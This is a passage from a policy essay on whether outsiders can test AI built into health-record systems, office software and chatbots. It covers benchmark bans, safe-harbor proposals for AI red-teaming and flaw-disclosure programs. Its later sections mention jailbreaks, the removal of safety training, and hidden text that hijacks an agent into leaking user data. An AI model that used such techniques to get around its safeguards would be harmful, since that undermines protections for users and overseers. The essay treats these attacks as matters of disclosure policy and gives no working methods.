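There is some evidence for this. Epic released a better sepsis model 17 months after the Michigan study publicized the old one's faults, though the publicity may not have been the reason. Customer dissatisfaction has hurt Oracle Health. Tate and Warburton report that its market share and customer satisfaction have fallen for three years in a row. In 2025 it lost a net 56 hospitals while Epic gained 77, according to TechTarget.

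Customers blamed Oracle for repeated layoffs, reorganizations and changes of direction, so its loss of customers is weak evidence that unsafe software drives hospitals away. Hospitals that chose Epic often mentioned how easily they could exchange records with their neighbors. Because a hospital has to choose the EHR as a whole, a vendor with that advantage can keep winning customers even if one of its AI tools performs badly.

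A vendor's reputation also depends on what other hospitals can find out, so an unpublished test or a confidential error report does it little damage. Epic's first sepsis model had no bad reputation before the Michigan study came out, so hospitals that adopted it earlier had no such warning.

Pressure on a vendor is weakest when its customers are unhappy but cannot leave. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had documented 149 cases of harm and paused the expansion of Oracle's electronic health record system for most of three years, but it still raised the ceiling of Oracle's contract by $17 billion.

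## Whether the same holds for AI platforms outside health care

Businesses outside health care also depend on a platform's owner when they want to check its AI. They keep their email and documents in office suites and run their databases on rented cloud computers, and the companies that sell these services now build AI into them. But anyone can open an account with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude and start testing it, whereas only a hospital, or someone it lets in, can test a tool inside the hospital's record system.

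| | AI inside an EHR | AI inside office software or a cloud service | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it | The hospital and people it admits | Any customer, but only on its own data | Anyone with an account |
| What limits publication | Little for certified software, otherwise the contract | The contract | Terms of use, and confidentiality agreements in some reward programs |
| Who must report errors | Nobody, unless the tool is a medical device | Usually nobody | Developers of the most powerful models, for serious incidents under EU law |
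| What leaving takes | Years, if the hospital has to replace the EHR | Often a large project to move data and software | Minutes for one user, longer for a company that built products on it |

### What a subscriber can and cannot find out

Outsiders have found many faults in chatbots after release. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list some of them in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customization service. The researchers who found these faults did not need a hospital's cooperation or patient data. By contrast, Epic's first sepsis model was in use for about three years before the Michigan study.

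Even with easy access to a chatbot, a tester can't tell how often its faults affect real users. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 deliberately difficult questions about medication and the chatbot answers 50 of them (5%) dangerously. If only 2% of users' real medication questions are that difficult, and the chatbot answers 0.1% of the others dangerously, the true rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. The tester's figure would be about 25 times the true rate. The developer could estimate the true rate from its users' conversations, which the tester can't see.

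Even a chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn whether a user took the wrong dose. A hospital's records contain both the sepsis score and what happened to the patient, so a hospital that can extract them can test its sepsis model better than almost anyone can test a chatbot.

Testers also have trouble telling which part of a chatbot failed or succeeded. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the request, or the interface cut off the answer. The developer may also change the model during a study.

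AI in office software falls between the two. A researcher can buy a subscription, fill the account with invented emails and see whether the assistant's summaries leave out anything important. But only an employer can test the assistant's summaries on its employees' real email, just as only a hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients.

### The benchmark ban

Clauses like the gag clauses in EHR contracts appeared earlier in business software. In 1982 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues wrote a speed test for databases, ran it on several products and published the results. Oracle's database was one of the slow ones. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, reported DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, called the department head and said, "You have to fire this guy."

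The university did not fire DeWitt, but Oracle and many other companies began to forbid customers to publish benchmark results, under what became known as the DeWitt clause. IBM still didn't use one in 2002, so a large database company could evidently do without it.

Researchers sometimes got around the ban on publishing benchmarks by calling a product "DBMS-X" (Olsson and Xin, 2021, *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*). Readers then learned that some database was slow but not which one to avoid. Hospitals had the same problem with the comparison of EHR vendors on Leapfrog's test, which did not name the vendors.

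Olsson and Xin work for Databricks, a database company that replaced its DeWitt clause with a reciprocal one in 2021. If a competitor tests Databricks, Databricks may test the competitor's product and publish the results, even if the competitor's terms forbid it. Databricks had just set a record on a standard benchmark, so it had a commercial reason to welcome comparisons. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, a blog post from the database company PlanetScale, says many cloud companies still restrict such comparisons.

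### New York's case against Network Associates

The best-known legal challenge to such a ban involved security software. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus products, printed restrictions on its disks and download page. One read, "The customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent." Another banned disclosing benchmark results without written approval.

In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion included Network Associates' firewall in a comparison of six products. The magazine appears to have asked for permission and been refused, but published the review anyway. The firewall did poorly, and Network Associates complained, quoting its restrictions on reviews. The New York attorney general investigated and sued the company.

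Network Associates argued that it had never enforced the restrictions, that there was no evidence they had deterred anyone, and that other software companies had similar terms. The court rejected this defense. A practice can break New York's consumer law if it has the capacity to deceive, so the attorney general did not have to prove that the restrictions had silenced any customer. EHR vendors later defended their gag clauses in much the same way.

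FindLaw's *People v. Network Associates* shows that the court ruled against the company in January 2003 on narrow grounds. The company called the restrictions "rules and regulations" on its disks, but the license agreement in the box didn't contain them and stated that it was the whole agreement. A customer could therefore think some law banned reviews. The court prohibited that wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting publication in any other way. It did not decide that every benchmark ban is illegal, and a clearly worded ban in the contract itself might avoid the problem.

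Vendors' one good argument for requiring consent was that a reviewer who contacts them first is more likely to test the latest version, as FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) explains. This matters even more for AI, since a vendor may change a model several times a year. But a tester can address the problem by stating the version and date, without giving the vendor a veto.

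### What the current terms allow

The May 11, 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, permit benchmarks on two conditions. Anyone who publishes one must disclose "all information necessary to replicate" it and must let AWS test their products in return. The second condition places no burden on a university or hospital that sells no software.

The first could be a serious obstacle in health care. AWS's generative services include HealthScribe, which companies can use to build AI scribes. A hospital that tested it on recordings of real visits could not publish the recordings, so others could not fully replicate the test. The hospital might have to use actors and invented patients instead, or ask AWS whether describing the method was enough.

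AWS is stricter about products it has not fully released. Customers who test them must keep both their observations and the products' existence confidential. EHR vendors can also silence early testers of certified software, but only until its release. AWS's terms for early products give no end date for the restriction.

Google Cloud's terms may have been even stricter. *DeWitt Clause*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, quotes terms that required customers to get "Google's prior written consent" before publishing benchmark results. Google may have changed them since.

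Chatbot terms restrict testing more often than they restrict publishing the results. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically" and to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The first ban would cover a script that sent ChatGPT 1,000 questions. Researchers can pay to use OpenAI's programming interface instead, but its answers may differ from those in the ChatGPT app. The second ban covers most attempts to test whether the safeguards work.

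### Protection for people who test in good faith

Longpre and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper because AI companies' terms of service gave the companies a reason to suspend or sue people looking for faults. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without warning or refunds, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

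Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven. Its evidence about fear among researchers is weaker because it comes from informal conversations with colleagues, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge left out people who had been too worried to start.

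They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows published rules, such as respecting other users' privacy and keeping a dangerous flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

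The legal promise is easier to keep, because a court can examine a tester's conduct afterwards. But when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the company has to decide immediately whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company unwilling to let others approve researchers could offer an open appeals process.

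Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. After reading a draft of it, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI. Organizations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorized work. The announcement doesn't name any adopters. That same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still urged developers to make such promises in their contracts without waiting for legislation.

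HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, which is a problem when several companies supply one product. Epic's scribe, for example, has used Microsoft's speech technology and models from Microsoft's cloud. If an EHR vendor adopted the safe harbor, the companies supplying its speech software or language model could still object to a test.

### Flaws that affect more than one company

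In March 2025, 34 researchers, again including Longpre, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that many people who find flaws in general-purpose AI report them to nobody, or to only one of the companies affected. Developers had relied on their own staff and chosen contractors, who could not find everything that went wrong among hundreds of millions of users. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the three remedies they proposed:

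1. a standard form for reporting a flaw, with rules of conduct for the people who report
2. legal and technical safe harbors like those in the 2024 paper
3. a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected company and track the repairs

The center matters because models trained on similar data, or built in similar ways, can share a flaw. According to Johnson, in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, the paper also recommended that governments buying software favor AI systems that outsiders have tested. A large hospital system could apply the same preference to its own purchases.

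*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 places to report AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, although nine allowed public disclosure. The forms had between seven and 53 questions. Most asked for the name of the model but not its version or the product the person had used it in, so a developer might be unable to reproduce the flaw. A hospital pharmacist would have even more trouble filling in such a form, since the EHR screen may not show which company's model wrote a draft.

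FLARE-AI is also the name of the free reporting tool these researchers built. It has six required questions, asks for more detail only where relevant and produces one report for several companies and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version released in July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. One is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. According to CMU, its experts can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and publish a warning for users. No law requires developers to act on these reports.

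Many smaller companies have less developed policies for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while 18% explicitly recognized those specific to AI. Companies that make the underlying models were the most likely to recognize AI-specific vulnerabilities. Many companies that build applications on those models had only generic policies. AI scribes are applications of this kind.

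### When secrecy protects people

Developers' strongest reason for restricting publication is the risk of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and publishing one before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker obtain, for example, instructions for a weapon. This argument gives an EHR vendor little reason to stop a hospital from reporting that an AI scribe writes "fifty" for "fifteen", because that information doesn't help attackers.

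Asking researchers to delay disclosure until a flaw is repaired is easy to justify, but some companies ask for much more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran reward programs for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement banned them from disclosing flaws, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications."

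These agreements could also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose system has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep the dangerous details secret but let researchers describe their findings once the flaw is fixed and warn governments and other developers at any time. Both test AI systems and would benefit from such terms, but cybersecurity researchers have long worked under similar ones.

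Anthropic showed in 2026 that a developer can do without such an agreement. It opened a program for reporting jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model assist with cyberattacks. Anyone could submit a jailbreak, warn other affected companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly cut off access to the model over its cyber abilities days after its launch. Hospitals have rarely had comparable government backing against an EHR vendor.

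OpenAI launched a wider safety program in March 2026. It rewards reports of attacks such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns. The 50% threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it would exclude a rare fault like the prednisone error.

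Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward program for a different reason. It considers them to need long-term work by many kinds of specialists, and asks users to report bad answers with buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or learn what happened to a report. SpaceXAI provides an email address, but when Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only response was an automatic reply.

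Like hospitals, developers may also fear that a record of a known danger will help someone sue them.

Privacy justifies fewer restrictions on testing a chatbot than on testing an EHR, because a tester can use invented questions without seeing anyone else's data. Privacy is a serious objection when researchers want users' real conversations, which can be as revealing as medical records. An intermediary can help here too. The University of Michigan has acted as one for research on Meta's social media data.

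### Rights of access in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in giving outsiders a legal right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator decides on each request, and the company can ask for changes if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

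The detailed procedure for giving researchers access to platform data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has been in force since October 29, 2025. It applies to research on risks to society as a whole, such as threats to public health, and covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as very large. A hospital's record system is not an online platform, so researchers can't use Article 40 to test a sepsis model. But a similar procedure would work well for alert logs, because a regulator could order a vendor to release them.

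The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with the models themselves and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, Meta refused, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most powerful models. Developers must normally have independent evaluators test these models, give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not retaliate against those who follow the rules and publish findings. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

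The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, which gives the code more force than a voluntary promise. But the developer still chooses the evaluators. The safety chapter also focuses on catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. An evaluator could meet all its requirements without checking whether the model confuses two drug names in a doctor's note.

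### Leaving

Someone who distrusts one chatbot can open an account with another in minutes. Switching takes more work for a company that has built a product on a model, because it must rewrite its instructions to the model and repeat its tests, but it can often keep the rest of the product. A platform owner such as Epic can therefore drop an unsafe model far more easily than a hospital can drop the platform.

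AI in office software is more like a native tool in an EHR. A business can turn off the assistant that summarizes its email, but it can use a competitor's only if the suite's owner lets the competitor read the mailbox. Switching to another suite means transferring years of messages and retraining everyone. That should still be easier than replacing an EHR, because an error in transferring a calendar entry rarely endangers a life.

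Cloud customers in Europe have some legal help in switching providers. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching, and AWS's terms incorporate an addendum on the Act and another on switching for eligible customers in the UK. US law gives a hospital leaving its EHR little help beyond the export of patients' records.

AI may also make old software easier to replace. McLaughlin, writing in The Information, reported that Databricks and Snowflake had launched AI services to help companies move out of older databases, which used to take a lot of time. Both companies sell the databases that customers would move to. Similar tools could help translate one EHR's export into another's format, but they would help less with the other work and expense of replacing an EHR.
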